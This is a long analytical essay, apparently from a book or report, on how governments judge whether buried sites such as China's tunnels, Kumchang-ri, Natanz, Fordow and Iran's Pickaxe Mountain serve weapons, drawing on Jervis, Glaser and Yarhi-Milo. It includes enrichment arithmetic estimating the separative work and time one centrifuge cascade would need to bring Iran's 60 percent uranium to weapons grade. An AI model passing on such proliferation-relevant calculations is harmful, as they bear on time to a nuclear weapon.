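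*China's Underground Great Wall*, a Belfer Center paper by the nuclear researcher Hui Zhang, explains the tunnels as a way to protect a small arsenal. China had pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so it needed a second-strike force, one that could survive an attack and retaliate. It could either build so many missiles that some would survive or hide a few in a very large space, as a submarine hides in the ocean. On this account, long tunnels let China manage with fewer warheads, which is the opposite of what Karber inferred. James Acton likewise argued, for the Carnegie Endowment, that a government as fearful as China's might well build 3,000 miles of tunnels for a small force.

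China's supply of fissile material offers a better test than either theory. Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium, or 3 to 4 kilograms each. China had about 1.8 tons left after its nuclear tests, enough for 450 to 600 warheads. It would also have needed 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium, and it had about 16. Kristensen estimated the actual arsenal at about 240 warheads, fewer than its plutonium allowed, because governments keep some material in reserve and need a missile or aircraft for each weapon. He also found that the study had misread at least one site, a valley near Kunming where the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for the missile launchers supposedly hidden there.

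Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, challenged the other sources for a large arsenal. He and Gregory Kulacki traced a figure of 2,350 warheads from Chinese blogs to a 1995 internet discussion, and from there to a Hong Kong magazine, which seems to have copied its details from a 1986 article by an American. Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) recounts this with considerable scorn.

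Karber replied that the low estimates were based on the assumptions that China had made no weapons material since 1991 and had not diverted plutonium from civilian reactors. He was right about that, but he offered no evidence that either assumption was false.

Nobody has counted the warheads in China's tunnels, so rivals' fears can be checked only against later estimates. Kristensen reports in *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal* that in 2012 the general in charge of American nuclear forces put China's arsenal at "several hundred" warheads. The Pentagon's estimates rose from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s through 2024, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) also estimate about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*.

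Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that official American figures have repeatedly been too low, and he quotes a US commander who agreed. If so, Kristensen's 2011 remark that projections tended to be "too much too soon" now looks mistaken. But this does not support the figure of 3,000 Chinese warheads in 2011, which would require the Pentagon's 2020 estimate to be too low by a factor of more than ten.

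### Why these cases give no error rate

| Case | Evidence at the time | Inference | Later check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, 2002 | Exiles' tip, large halls under earth, secrecy | Enrichment plant for weapons | IAEA inspections from 2003 | Enrichment plant confirmed; its weapons purpose still disputed |
| Kumchang-ri, 1998 | Excavated soil, dams, the Yongbyon construction crew | Reactor or reprocessing plant | American visits in 1999 and 2000 | Empty tunnels, unsuitable for a reactor |
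| Iraq, 2002 to 2003 | Defectors, failed searches | Hidden weapons underground | Iraq Survey Group | No stockpiles and no nuclear weapons programme |
| China, 2011 | 3,000 miles of tunnel, a mile between missiles | Perhaps 3,000 warheads | Later official and independent estimates | A few hundred warheads |

These cases are weak evidence of how often buried sites serve weapons. By a simple count, rivals were right in one case out of four, or three out of six if Fordow and Dimona are added, although the American suspicion of Dimona did not depend on anything underground.

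Some weapons sites are missing from the count because rivals never find them, so nobody raises an alarm even though one would be justified. Karber described a Chinese reactor complex with 21 kilometres of tunnels under a mountain, meant to make material for new warheads after a nuclear war had begun. By his account it sat unused for 25 years, and outsiders learned of it only when China made it public.

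Harmless sites are missing for a different reason. Karber also said that China was digging more tunnels than the rest of the world combined, many of them for roads and railways, and Quinones made a similar point about North Korea. Almost none of this digging made the news, and no inspector visited the tunnels to confirm they were harmless.

As an invented example, suppose governments have buried 200 sites, ten of which are weapons plants. Rivals accuse six of the weapons plants and six harmless sites. Later evidence confirms four of these accusations and refutes four. Anyone reading the history would see eight famous cases, half of them weapons plants, and might think that half of all buried sites are weapons plants, when the true share is one in twenty.

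The way cases are settled also biases the record. A government with a real weapons plant has more reason than an innocent one to refuse a visit, so voluntary inspections probably overrepresent harmless sites. Leaks and seized documents probably overrepresent real weapons sites, since few people risk their lives to smuggle out evidence that a site is harmless.

Other suspicions are never resolved. In July 2003 American officials suspected that North Korea was running a second, secret plutonium plant, because detectors had picked up krypton-85, a gas that plutonium production releases, and it did not seem to come from Yongbyon. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Reportedly Operating Secret Nuclear Facility* (2003) describes the evidence as inconclusive, and nobody has publicly identified such a plant.

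### What did the correct readings have?

North Korea is the cleanest comparison because American intelligence assessed the same government twice within a few years. In 1998 analysts relied on excavated soil, dams and a construction crew, and they were wrong about Kumchang-ri. By 2002 they had evidence that North Korea was buying materials for enrichment (Kerr, *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, 2002). They were right that it had an enrichment programme, but they disagreed for years about how advanced it was. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment hall.

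Purchases were also part of the evidence at Natanz. The exiles who exposed the plant named Kala Electric as a front company for the enrichment project, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspectors later found traces of enriched uranium at the company's workshop near Tehran.

Procurement records can also mislead. Before the 2003 war, American agencies cited Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes as evidence that it was building centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, and the Iraq Survey Group came to agree. An order for tubes that fit both rockets and centrifuges is weaker evidence of a centrifuge programme than an order for parts that fit only centrifuges. Earth-moving is usually weaker evidence still, because it has so many purposes.

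Exiles were right about Natanz and wrong about Iraq. Their motives don't explain the difference, since both the Iranian opposition group and al-Haideri wanted the government they were describing to fall. But the Iranian group identified a site where satellite photographs showed large halls being built into the ground, and inspectors could then look there for centrifuges. Al-Haideri described hidden rooms in wells and under buildings, where photographs could neither support nor contradict him.

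Nuclear material is the most telling evidence, but it usually becomes available late. When Boucher spoke in December 2002, inspectors had not yet taken any samples at Natanz. An unfinished plant contains no uranium whatever its purpose, so the absence of uranium at Kumchang-ri would not have cleared it. The useful evidence was the shape of the rooms. Fordow was also unfinished when inspectors first saw it, but its layout was plainly that of an enrichment plant. At Kumchang-ri the Americans found bare rock and chambers that would not fit a reactor.

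## Is burial a sign of fear or of hostile plans?

Inspectors could test the suspicions about Kumchang-ri by walking through its tunnels. When nobody can get inside a site, observers rely on general assumptions about why their rival would dig. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis described the two most common. In the spiral model, a rival arms out of fear, which threats make worse, while in the deterrence model it arms out of ambition, which only firmness can stop.

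### Two readings of a rival's arming

In the spiral model, a state with no wish to attack anyone arms because it can't be sure that others will leave it alone. Its neighbours see the weapons but not the motive, so they arm too, and the first state concludes that it was right to worry. Jervis added that leaders who mean no harm tend to assume their rivals know this, so if a rival arms anyway, they rule out fear as the reason and suspect aggression. The usual example is Europe before 1914.

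A government that threatens to bomb another's nuclear plants can easily mistake a tunnel dug out of fear for evidence of a bomb program. It knows that it would attack only to stop a bomb, so it thinks that a peaceful builder has nothing to fear and would not need to bury its plants.

The deterrence model assumes a state that wants to expand. Its leaders test whether others will resist, and they take each concession as a reason to ask for more. War comes when they underestimate their opponents' resolve. The usual example is Hitler in the 1930s.

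According to an MIT OpenCourseWare memo on Jervis's chapter, leaders in both the spiral model and the deterrence model choose a policy that leads to war because they wrongly expect it to make the other side comply. The mistaken policy is threats in the spiral model and concessions in the deterrence model.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| Why the rival digs | It expects an attack | It wants to keep pursuing an aim that others would stop |
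| What more threats will do | Make it dig deeper | Make it give up, if it believes them |
| What the observer should do | Reassure it and hold back | Stand firm and raise the price |
| Price if the model is wrong | An aggressor gains time and confidence | A frightened state arms further, and a war may follow that neither side wanted |

Jervis thought that supporters of the two models often disagreed less about theory than about the particular rival they faced. Each model fits some states. But neither side learns much from a new tunnel, because each can explain it. An observer who assumes the rival is ambitious issues threats, sees it dig deeper and takes this as confirmation, while one who assumes the rival is afraid can attribute every new tunnel to fear.

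Better information would not end every spiral. *Three Types of Spirals*, by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, describes one type in which a state protects itself "deliberately and wittingly" in ways that also threaten others. A state may know that its tunnel will alarm its neighbours and dig anyway, because it fears bombs more than their suspicion.

### Choosing a policy without knowing the motive

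Suppose, with invented numbers, that reassuring an ambitious builder does the observer 10 units of harm, because the builder uses the time to finish a weapon. Threatening a frightened builder does 4 units of harm, through wasted effort and a higher risk of war. The right policy does none. If p is the chance that the builder is ambitious, the expected harm is 10p from reassurance and 4(1 − p) from threats. The two are equal when p is 4/14, or about 29 percent.

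An observer who starts near that point can change policy on very little evidence. At a 25 percent probability of hostile intent, reassurance has the lower expected loss (2.5 against 3). At 35 percent, firmness does (2.6 against 3.5). So a tunnel that hardly changes an analyst's opinion might still lead a government to switch from talking to threatening. Two governments that agree about the tunnel might also act differently because one has more to lose from a rival's bomb.

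Jervis recommended looking for policies that work well if the observer has judged the rival correctly and do tolerable damage if not. If such a policy leads to a loss of 3 against an ambitious builder and 1 against a frightened one, its expected loss is 1 + 2p, where p is the probability that the builder is ambitious. It is then the best choice when p is between 12.5 and 50 percent, which covers most cases of real doubt.

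In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), the American political scientist Charles Glaser argued that analysts of military strategy often overlook how it affects an adversary's basic goals and the adversary's view of the defender's resolve. He also distinguished greedy states, which want to expand for reasons other than security, from states that would expand only because they feel insecure. A state can be both greedy and insecure, and the threats that restrain its greed then make it feel less secure.

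Glaser's advice for an observer who can't tell whether it faces a greedy state or an insecure one depends on the weapons available. If the observer can defend itself, or retaliate, without putting the other side's safety at risk, it should, because such forces discourage a greedy state without frightening an insecure one. If its only effective forces are also good for attacking, it has to risk acting on a guess about the other side's motives.

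By this standard, threatening to bomb a nuclear plant is a poor way to prevent a weapon, because it endangers what a frightened builder is digging to protect. Retaliatory forces and missile defences would do better, but they make a rival's bomb less useful without preventing it. A government that thinks it could not live with a rival's bomb will not accept them as a substitute, and for that government the middle policy may cost far more than 3.

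Fear and hostile plans also overlap. A government that wants a bomb only out of fear still counts as hostile, so concluding that it dug a tunnel out of fear doesn't rule out hostile plans. The motive does affect the remedy, because a government driven by fear, unlike one driven by ambition, might accept safety instead of a bomb.

### Soviet shelters

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed outside experts to write a competing assessment of Soviet strategy. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet objectives, which became known as Team B. The panel argued that the CIA had projected American ideas onto Moscow. Many Americans believed that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because neither could survive one, and in 1972 the two had signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Team B held that Soviet leaders did not think this way and were preparing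 to fight and win a nuclear war.

Civil defence was part of the evidence. The Soviet Union was building blast shelters for its leaders and essential workers, it had plans to evacuate its cities, and a general who was also a deputy defence minister ran the programme. The United States had largely given up on sheltering its own population. If the threat of retaliation deters a government from attacking, reducing the damage it would suffer weakens that deterrent. Pipes put the wider argument to the public in a 1977 *Commentary* article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War".

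The CIA published its study, *Soviet Civil Defense*, in July 1978. Its analysts agreed that the programme was large and that the military ran it. They estimated that it had more than 100,000 full-time staff and that copying it would cost the United States about $2 billion a year. Shelters could hold about 110,000 leaders, nearly all of them at every level, but only 10 to 20 percent of people in cities.

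The analysts then estimated how far this would reduce casualties in a war. With a few hours' warning, the Soviet Union would suffer well over 100 million casualties. Two or three days of preparation could cut the number by more than half, and a week or more could bring it to the low tens of millions. Most of the reduction came from evacuating cities, not from shelters. They concluded that Soviet leaders could have no confidence in how well these defences would work, and that the programme would not embolden them to run a higher risk of nuclear attack.

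Moscow's reliance on evacuation counts against a plan for surprise attack, because moving tens of millions of people out of cities takes days and American satellites would have detected it. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that Moscow might empty its cities during a crisis and then dare Washington to fight. The leaders' bunkers would have been useful in either case, and also if the United States struck first.

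Fear could also explain much of the same evidence. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and its civil defence organisation dated from 1932, before anyone had nuclear weapons. American leaders had bunkers too, including a secret one for Congress under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia, which was not taken as a sign that Congress expected to win a nuclear war.

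After the Cold War, John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for the Pentagon. In *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995) they concluded that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and underestimate how much the prospect of nuclear war deterred Soviet leaders. Retired officers have reasons to describe their old plans as defensive, so the interviews aren't decisive, but they fit the CIA's reading better than Team B's. Soviet planners did prepare to fight a nuclear war and come out of it as well as they could, but Team B was wrong to infer from this that they were willing to start one.

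### Pickaxe Mountain

On 2 July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed an above-ground building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Anadolu Agency, the Turkish news service, describes the incident as sabotage widely attributed to Israel. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, soon announced that a replacement would be built "in the heart of the mountain" nearby.

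Tunnelling began late that year in Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, known abroad as Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometres south of the enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2022 that the halls lay between 78 and 145 metres below the summit. In *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*, Sutherland and Cleary (2026) quote James Acton, who thinks the facility is very likely at least 100 metres down and that bombers could at best try to collapse its entrances.

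The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in June 2025, but not Pickaxe Mountain. Analysts disagree about what Iran did at Pickaxe Mountain in the following months. Joseph Rodgers of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared satellite images from 30 June and 30 September. He concluded in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity* that Iran had stepped up construction, built a wall round the site and extended two tunnel entrances.

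Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, found late-stage work proceeding at the same pace as before the war and noted that much of the wall was already up by late March. They also thought the United States might have spared the site because it was not yet operating. The disagreement over pace matters because a sudden burst of digging would show that Iran was responding to the strikes, while steady work would show that it was carrying on with an existing plan.

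A second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. According to Sutherland and Cleary, an interim ceasefire lasted only weeks before fighting resumed on 7 July. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that Israel believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain in the autumn of 2025, after the first strikes. Hindustan Times' *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges Into Pickaxe Mountain* carries the Journal's account, in which Albright calls the claim plausible. According to the same account, Israel's prime minister was trying to persuade President Trump to resume all-out attacks, so his government had a strong interest in having the claim believed. Asked about the claim on 21 July, Trump said that Iran might have moved the centrifuges but "we don't have it on record".

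In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Joseph Bermudez (2026), an imagery analyst at CSIS, reviewed six years of satellite pictures and found more construction in 2026 than at any earlier time. Iran had raised and hardened the entrances, paved the roads inside the site and cleared away excavated rock. The work seemed to have moved from digging to fitting out the interior.

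CSIS could "neither refute nor substantiate" the Israeli claim, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran said to step up work at Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). Its analysts thought the site probably couldn't enrich uranium yet, if that was its purpose, because they saw continuous construction, no tightening of internal security and only construction vehicles. These observations are weaker evidence against storage, because crated centrifuges need no power or cooling and trucks could have delivered them between satellite passes.

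### Three possible purposes

NDTV's *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) lists the purposes that the CSIS analysts considered. Iran might be building the assembly hall that Salehi announced in 2020, or an enrichment plant for its stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Or it might be moving in the metallurgy and chemical conversion work that the 2025 strikes destroyed at Isfahan, which a state needs to turn enriched uranium into bomb parts.

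The size of the site can't separate these purposes, because finishing the enrichment of the 60 percent stock would need very little room. Take 60 percent uranium as the feed, 90 percent as the product and 20 percent as the tails. Each kilogram of product then needs 1.75 kilograms of feed and leaves 0.75 kilograms of tails, and the separative work is

1 × 1.758 + 0.75 × 0.832 − 1.75 × 0.081 ≈ 2.24 SWU

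Producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from Iran's enriched stock would take about 56 SWU, compared with about 3,850 from natural uranium. One cascade of 170 IR-6 centrifuges could do that in about twelve days at the 10 SWU a year that Iran claims for each machine, or in a little over three weeks at half that rate. The whole stock would yield enough for about ten bombs. One cascade would fit in a corner of a hall built to assemble thousands of centrifuges.

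Iran says the site is only for making and assembling centrifuges and that no nuclear activity takes place there. If that is true, leaving the site off the list of declared nuclear facilities may not be a breach, because Iran's basic safeguards agreement covers nuclear material and assembling centrifuges uses none. But Iran would have had to report an enrichment plant under the newer version of Code 3.1.

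### Threats and inspections

The IAEA has asked for information about Pickaxe Mountain and for access to it, and Iran has provided neither. In September 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian said that satellite images couldn't show what was happening there and called for IAEA inspectors to check. Rodgers points out that Pezeshkian's government was keeping those inspectors out.

Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain. On 13 July 2026 he said, "We're going to take out Pickaxe Mountain. Tell the Iranians to be ready." La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026) reports his later statements. In September he said the United States might hit the mountain very soon, and on 10 November he said it might have to. On 26 November he called the mountain the first target if strikes resumed, but also said Americans had seen no real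 activity there.

JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that Iran told the IAEA in November that inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening its nuclear facilities. According to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied on 19 November by accusing Iran of "stonewalling" over the plants bombed in 2025. They added that inspectors had long been ready to return and that no technical obstacle remained.

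On 29 November, Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor, gave Iran's fullest explanation of burial as a response to fear. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that he said Iran had built its underground sites because the United States and Israel threatened to attack, and that all of Iran's nuclear facilities had been under IAEA supervision.

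Eslami's explanation fits Pickaxe Mountain fairly well, since the tunnelling followed the sabotage within months. It fits Fordow less well because, according to the archive, that project dates to 2004 or earlier and was tied to weapons. His claim about supervision is historically wrong, since Iran hid both Natanz and Fordow.

### Why digging after an attack shows so little

After June 2025 any Iranian government, whether its plans were peaceful or hostile, would have wanted more rock over its remaining nuclear facilities. In the burial model's terms, an air attack had become much more likely, and the destruction of other plants had made each surviving one harder to replace. American bombers had also just used their heaviest conventional bombs against Fordow, which was a reason to go deeper.

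If 95 percent of hostile governments and 90 percent of peaceful ones would keep digging after such an attack, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. An observer who thought there was a 60 percent chance that Iran wanted a weapon would raise that estimate to 61 percent on seeing the construction. The 2026 surge is therefore very poor evidence of purpose, though good evidence that the site will be harder to destroy.

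The attack itself may have changed Iran's intentions. Leaders who had been content to keep the option of a weapon may decide, after two bombing campaigns, that only a weapon will prevent a third. Observers who think this likely should raise their estimate that Iran intends to build a weapon, but because of the bombing, which would justify the change even if Iran had dug nothing.

*Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes another Iranian site, a previously unidentified complex near Behjatabad, about 40 miles from Pickaxe Mountain. Building work became visible there in December 2025, and by 24 November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances. Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, thought it could be a missile base because its location and entrances resemble those of other Iranian bases. The Institute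 for Science and International Security said it couldn't rule out a nuclear purpose. If Iran buries its missiles as readily as its centrifuges, a new tunnel is weak evidence of what will go inside.

### What could tell fear from ambition

It helps to check whether the plans to bury a facility are older than the threat to it. Iran had put its centrifuge assembly hall above ground and moved it into a mountain only after saboteurs blew it up, which is consistent with fear. But Albright and colleagues describe a tunnel complex that Iran built in the same mountains in 2007, left unused for more than a decade, and began to reactivate around 2020. So Iran was interested in these mountains before the sabotage, although by 2007 it already had reason to fear an attack on Natanz.

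The first threat to a government with old enemies is hard to date. Moscow's civil defence programme began more than a decade before the nuclear rivalry, which weakens the case that it was part of a plan to win a nuclear war. For Iran, the most useful evidence would be a design drawing for Pickaxe Mountain from before July 2020 that showed an enrichment hall, but nobody has published one.

Observers can also look at what the builder chooses to protect. Soviet shelters had room for nearly all the leaders but only a small minority of city dwellers, which suggests that the regime cared most about staying in control after an attack. That priority is compatible with fear. Nobody outside Iran knows what is under the rock at Pickaxe Mountain, but Iran's choices at its bombed sites offer a clue. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear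 Sites* found that, five months after the 2025 strikes, Iran had cleaned up at least three bombed sites linked to weapons design but had made no comparable effort at the bombed enrichment sites.

The institute also reported that Iran had nearly finished rebuilding a fourth site, Taleghan 2, which an attack had destroyed in 2024. The site now contained a large cylindrical chamber that could be a vessel for testing high explosives, a step in developing a bomb. The chamber is more worrying than anything visible at Pickaxe Mountain, because such a chamber has far fewer uses than a tunnel. But the evidence comes from satellite pictures, and the clean-up at the site may have been an effort to salvage equipment or remove traces of past work.

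The most direct way to tell fear from hostile plans is to see what the builder does when the danger recedes. A builder acting out of fear should slow down or open up, while one with hostile plans should use the time to gain an advantage. Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow in January 2016 under the 2015 nuclear agreement and resumed in November 2019, eighteen months after the United States left the agreement. This suggests that Iran would give up using a buried plant for the right terms, though those terms included sanctions relief and Iran kept the tunnels.

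The 2026 ceasefire was a poorer test of Iran's motives. According to i24NEWS's *Israel believes Iran moved nuclear centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*, CNN reviewed satellite images of construction vehicles entering and leaving the mountain and said that this might violate a memorandum in which Iran had promised to keep its nuclear sites unchanged. But either an ambitious government or a frightened one that expected the truce to fail would have kept building, and the truce did fail within weeks.

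Continued digging in peacetime can also come from habit, because large construction projects acquire budgets and workforces that remain after the original reasons for building are gone. In 1996 the New York Times reported that Russia was still building a huge underground complex at Yamantau Mountain in the Urals, years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian officials gave several different explanations for it.

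Washington could run a better test at Pickaxe Mountain, because it controls much of the threat. It could promise not to strike the site for a fixed period if Iran lets inspectors visit. Iran has said that threats keep inspectors out, so a refusal would be strong evidence against its explanation. The United States would also give up fairly little by promising this while its officials see no activity there that needs bombing. Iran could still use the time to finish the halls, so inspectors would have to visit at the start of the period and see every tunnel.

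## Which evidence of intent do leaders act on?

A good test of a builder's motives is of little use if the people who decide on war rely on other evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, compares three accounts of how governments judge an adversary's intentions.

### Three accounts

On the first account, observers look at military capabilities, so they should think a rival more hostile when it builds up its forces and less hostile when it cuts them. On the second, they look at costly actions other than arming, such as invading a weaker country, withdrawing from one or signing an arms control treaty. This second account applies the theory of costly signals to foreign policy, and it implies that observers should ignore costless assurances.

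The third account is Yarhi-Milo's own selective attention thesis, that leaders and intelligence agencies notice different things. Leaders give weight to evidence that fits their expectations of the adversary, and to evidence that is revealing according to their own theories. They also favour vivid information, which is concrete, easy to imagine, emotionally engaging or close at hand. An example is a conversation with the adversary's leader, as opposed to a table of its missiles. Intelligence agencies spend most of their effort tracking weapons and troops, and they use the resulting expertise to judge intentions as well.

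She tested the three accounts on President Carter's administration, President Reagan's second term and Britain's reading of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Her sources were more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviews with former officials. She checked whether judgements changed when the evidence favoured by each account changed, and whether officials gave that evidence as their reason. The second check matters because a rival often arms and invades in the same few years, so timing alone can't show which of the two changed a leader's mind.

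### Officials who disagreed

Carter's advisers interpreted the same Soviet actions differently. When Soviet and Cuban forces backed Ethiopia against Somalia in 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw this as part of a larger Soviet plan, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were exploiting an opportunity. That February Brzezinski sent Carter a table sorting Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. He left out Soviet military capabilities, although the build-up would have helped his case.

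Carter wavered until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, which changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else had during his presidency. Six months earlier he had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna and come home believing they understood each other. Brezhnev now claimed the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter took as an insult to his intelligence. Vance thought the invasion was an aberration with a mainly defensive motive, and he held that view long afterwards.

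The intelligence agencies inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet military strength. The CIA and the State Department's analysts thought Moscow was opportunistic, while the military agencies thought it was expansionist. Agencies that judged Soviet forces to be stronger also expected more aggression.

Reagan began his second term convinced that the Soviet Union was expansionist, but by mid-1988 he and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had changed their minds. They were persuaded partly by actions that demanded a lot of Mikhail Gorbachev, above all the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and his proposals for competitive elections and an independent judiciary. Reagan also gave weight to evidence that demanded little of Gorbachev. He relied on his impressions from their four summits, and he was struck that people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to receive exit permits.

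Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary until 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the 1987 missile treaty nor the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims. Intelligence analysts treated Gorbachev's offers as tactics in their joint estimates until mid-1989.

In Britain, Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the settlement in eastern Europe. He based this on Hitler's writings, German speeches and the militarisation of German society. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, trusted his own impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he told his sister that Hitler had seemed "a man who could be relied upon". Some of Chamberlain's ministers pointed to Hitler's broken promises, but he changed his mind only after March 1939, when Hitler occupied the rest of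 Czechoslovakia, breaking assurances he had given Chamberlain in person.

The British military chiefs meanwhile tried to work out when Germany would be strong enough to fight. In April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942. Their case is a weaker test of how intelligence agencies judge intentions, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence.

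Officials can disagree about a rival's intent without being irrational. Suppose two of them see evidence that is three times as likely if the rival is hostile as if it is not. One starts with a 10 percent estimate of hostility and ends at 25, and the other starts at 60 and ends at 82. They still disagree, though both have raised their estimates. Weinberger and Vance are better evidence for the selective attention thesis than disagreement alone, because neither changed his view at all while in office.

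The evidence about vividness is harder to interpret. The invasion of Afghanistan and the occupation of Czechoslovakia were both vivid and costly, so it is unclear which property changed anyone's mind. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that her hypothesis can't predict when a particular leader will change his view, only how likely he is to do so compared with colleagues who began with different beliefs. The clearest example of vividness having an effect is Chamberlain's trust in Hitler's word, since the assurances cost Hitler nothing.

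Yarhi-Milo did not try to judge whether anyone's assessment was right, but her cases suggest that vivid evidence can mislead leaders or help them. Chamberlain's impressions of Hitler were disastrous, while Reagan's impressions of Gorbachev led him to a sounder view than his intelligence agencies had at the time.

### Do costly signals protect a nuclear programme?

In the conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (2015), Matthew Fuhrmann looked at nuclear programmes. He listed 31 countries that had at least one enrichment or reprocessing plant at some point and studied them over the years 1945 to 2000, leaving out those that had openly tested a bomb. For each year he recorded whether a neighbour or a major power had started a military dispute with the country, which could be anything from a threat to a war.

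Fuhrmann then compared three costly signals with whether the country's leader had once taken part in a rebellion. The signals were a public pledge to build a bomb, joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and heavy investment in nuclear electricity. He expected other governments to treat a rebel past as a sign of aggression and a tendency to break rules.

| | Chance of a dispute, simple comparison | After allowing for power, distance, past disputes and other factors | Among established rivals |
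|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge to build a bomb | About twice as high | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Joining the treaty | About 40 percent lower | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Large nuclear power industry | Nearly 30 percent lower | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Leader a former rebel | Three times as high | 67 percent higher | No significant effect |

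Fuhrmann concludes that governments judge a country's nuclear programme more by who leads the country than by the costly signals it sends. But he measures disputes and has to assume that they reflect beliefs. A government may be suspicious of a neighbour's reactor without threatening anyone, or may threaten the neighbour for an unrelated reason, such as a border.

He also ran a narrower test on attacks against nuclear plants and serious plans for such attacks, but he had only 40 instances outside the Second World War. A rebel past had no significant effect until he restored cases that his rules had excluded, such as Israel's plans to bomb plants in Pakistan. With so few instances, his tests could also have missed an effect of costly signals.

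The result for nuclear electricity bears on Fordow, which Western governments said was the wrong size for making reactor fuel. Fuhrmann estimates that a country with a large power industry to explain its enrichment was no safer from threats than one without. The result for rivals matters more for buried sites, because governments that study each other's tunnels are usually rivals already. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader in 2025, had opposed the Shah and spent time in his prisons. Fuhrmann's results give little reason to think this history affected how Israel or the United States judged Iran, since both had been its rivals for decades.

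### Reassurance and the 2015 agreement

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used two survey experiments on the American public, run around the time of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, to test whether costly signals of reassurance changed what people believed. Many Americans had strong opinions about Iran, whereas Quek's signalling experiments used an invented Country X.

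Respondents who already distrusted Iran discounted the costly signal, and those who needed the least reassurance updated the most. The signal therefore drove opponents and supporters of a deal further apart, although the theory predicts that it should bring them closer together. The respondents weren't officials, but Weinberger reacted to Gorbachev's concessions in much the same way.

The problem may be worse when people decide in groups. Kertzer describes an experiment in which groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less in response to new information. A cabinet that has decided what a tunnel is for may therefore be harder to reassure than any of its members alone.

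### A plant inside a mountain

If leaders think as Yarhi-Milo describes, they will give too much weight to a secret plant's location inside a mountain and too little to the output of its centrifuges, because the mountain is easier to picture. Yet in the Fordow capacity dispute, the difference between 0.44 and 1.5 SWU per machine changed the time needed for a bomb from years to months. The officials who briefed reporters in 2009 made the output easier to picture by describing it as "a bomb or two a year".

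This application rests partly on her finding that the leaders in all three of her cases rarely cited counts of an adversary's weapons to explain their view of its intentions. The intelligence estimates relied heavily on such counts.

Applying her findings to buried facilities is an extension, because none of her cases depended on a buried site. The leaders she studied were moved by people they had met and promises made to them in person, and a satellite photograph of a tunnel is much less personal. She also studied what leaders thought of a country's whole foreign policy, which is a broader question than the purpose of one building.

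Secrecy may affect leaders more than deep burial does. Carter and Chamberlain changed their views when they felt that someone had lied to them personally, and discovering a hidden plant can provoke the same feeling. But anger doesn't always change policy. American officials felt duped by Israel in 1960 and still publicly welcomed its assurances about Dimona.

Agencies that count carefully can still reason in a circle, as Yarhi-Milo found in estimates of Soviet power. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. The equivalent mistake with a buried hall would be to assume that it is for weapons, calculate its output as if it held the best centrifuges the state could build, and then cite that output as evidence of its purpose.

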